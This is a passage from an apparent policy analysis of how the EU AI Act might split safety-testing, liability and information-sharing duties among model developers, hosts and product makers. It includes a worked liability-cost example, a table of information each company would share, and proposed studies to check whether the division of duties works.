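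The case for putting duties on developers is partly practical, since they are few and large, and a regulator can find them. A fix to a model's weights reaches every later product, including those from companies too small to run serious tests. A developer can also notice the same fault in many customers' products when each customer has seen it only once. Responsibility would also be easy to assign, which Narayanan and Kapoor think helps explain why people treat safety as a property of models.

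A model developer's own tests can miss a danger that appears only in another company's harness, as with GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent. The company that writes the harness can test the two together. It also knows who will use the product and can remove a dangerous tool. However, most of the product teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark of their own, and a legal duty to test would not by itself give them the skill to build one.

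Liability can also reduce testing if it falls on the wrong company. Suppose a combined test costs a product maker $c$ and lowers the chance of a loss $L$ by $\Delta p$. If the product maker has to pay a share $s$ of any loss, it saves money by testing only when

$$s\,\Delta p\,L > c.$$

Suppose a €6,000 test lowers the chance of a €1 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. The test is worth running because it reduces the expected loss by €15,000. But if the model developer has to pay 80% of any loss, the product maker saves only €3,000, less than the test costs, and has a financial reason to skip it. The developer would save €12,000 and so would be willing to pay for the test, but it may not know that the product exists. A contract could solve this by making the test a condition of access to the model. This condition is easier to enforce with a bank than with thousands of small customers who accept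 standard terms online.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* allocates duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Control alone would divide the work among all three companies. The developer would test the weights and document what the weights require from other software. The host would show that its service behaves like the developer's reference version. The product maker would test the assembled system, since it alone chooses the tools and permissions. That division seems the most sensible for ordinary products, provided the developer and host have to supply what the product maker needs for its test. For dangers that remain when weights are stolen or published, such as help with making a pathogen, the main duty has to stay with the developer.

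### What the companies would have to tell each other

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists what suppliers might share under several of the Act's high-risk requirements, including average performance and how it varies, events that make it worse, test methods, vulnerabilities, updates and logs. The K2 results and the earlier failures suggest some additions. The product maker also has to share information with its suppliers.

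| Company | Information for a combined test |
|---|---|
| Developer | Exact model version; expected input format, including earlier tool calls; known failures and what triggers them; test methods and results; reference outputs for a fixed set of requests; notice of updates |
| Host | Inference software version, precision and token-selection settings; anything it adds to or removes from requests; logs of what the model received and returned; notice of changes |
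| Product maker | Intended use and users; standing instructions, tools and permissions; typical and worst expected inputs; highest acceptable rate of each harm; failures seen in use |

Much of the information needed to test the combination is commercially sensitive. Schnurr suggests publishing general facts, sharing performance data under confidentiality agreements, and giving the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. Reference outputs are useful because they reveal little about how the developer trained the model. A product maker with confidential data can run the combined test itself and report only the failures.

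An answer within 14 days is fast enough for designing a product but too slow for an update that is already live. California lets developers publish their report at the same time as the new model, which gives customers no time to test. Suppliers should announce updates without waiting for customers to ask, and keep the old version available while customers test the new one. Carmakers' suppliers already write down their assumptions for parts developed as safety elements out of context, but those parts do not usually change suddenly once they are in a car.

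Deciding which companies must share information with each other is harder. Article 25 refers to agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier. An agent that uses five models and ten outside tools might need 15 agreements, and some of the tools may be websites that it finds only while working. Schnurr would instead pass information along existing contracts, with each supplier collecting what it needs from its own suppliers. He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. The research series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which may sell such components themselves, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions.

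His approach would reduce paperwork, but it has a gap where weights are free to download. A recruiter might have a contract with a host that downloaded the model and has no agreement with its developer about the recruiter's product. The chain of contracts would stop at the host, even though the developer might be the only company that knows what format the model expects.

### Evidence that a division of duties works

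Regulators could plant faults to test how well the companies have divided the testing duties. With the companies' consent, a host might run the model at lower numerical precision on a test service, or a developer might change the format of tool calls in a trial version. Independent testers would record which company noticed the fault, how long it took, and whether the warning reached the company that could fix it. The division of duties would be failing if each company's tests passed while the fault remained in the product.

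Repeated comparisons of hosts would also help show whether publishing the K2 results made hosts fix their software. If it did, the gap between the best and worst hosts should shrink from one round to the next, including on the half of the requests that Moonshot has not published. A gain on the published half alone might only mean that hosts had tuned their services to those requests.

The EU's dates also offer a rough natural experiment, because the high-risk duties reach listed uses such as hiring eight months before they reach systems in regulated products. Researchers could sample both groups before December 2027 and again the following summer, and check what share of makers had tested the current combination of model, host and harness. If that share goes from $a_0$ to $a_1$ in the first group and from $b_0$ to $b_1$ in the second, the estimated effect of the duties is

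$$(a_1-a_0)-(b_1-b_0).$$

With 200 new or redesigned systems in each of the four samples, the standard error would be at most about 7 percentage points, so the study could detect a rise of 15 points or more. Makers in the second group may start preparing early, which would hide part of the effect. More testing would be only a first sign of success, so the researchers should run their own tests on a sample of the products to see whether harmful failures had become rarer. Incident reports alone could mislead them, because companies that start looking for failures will probably report more.
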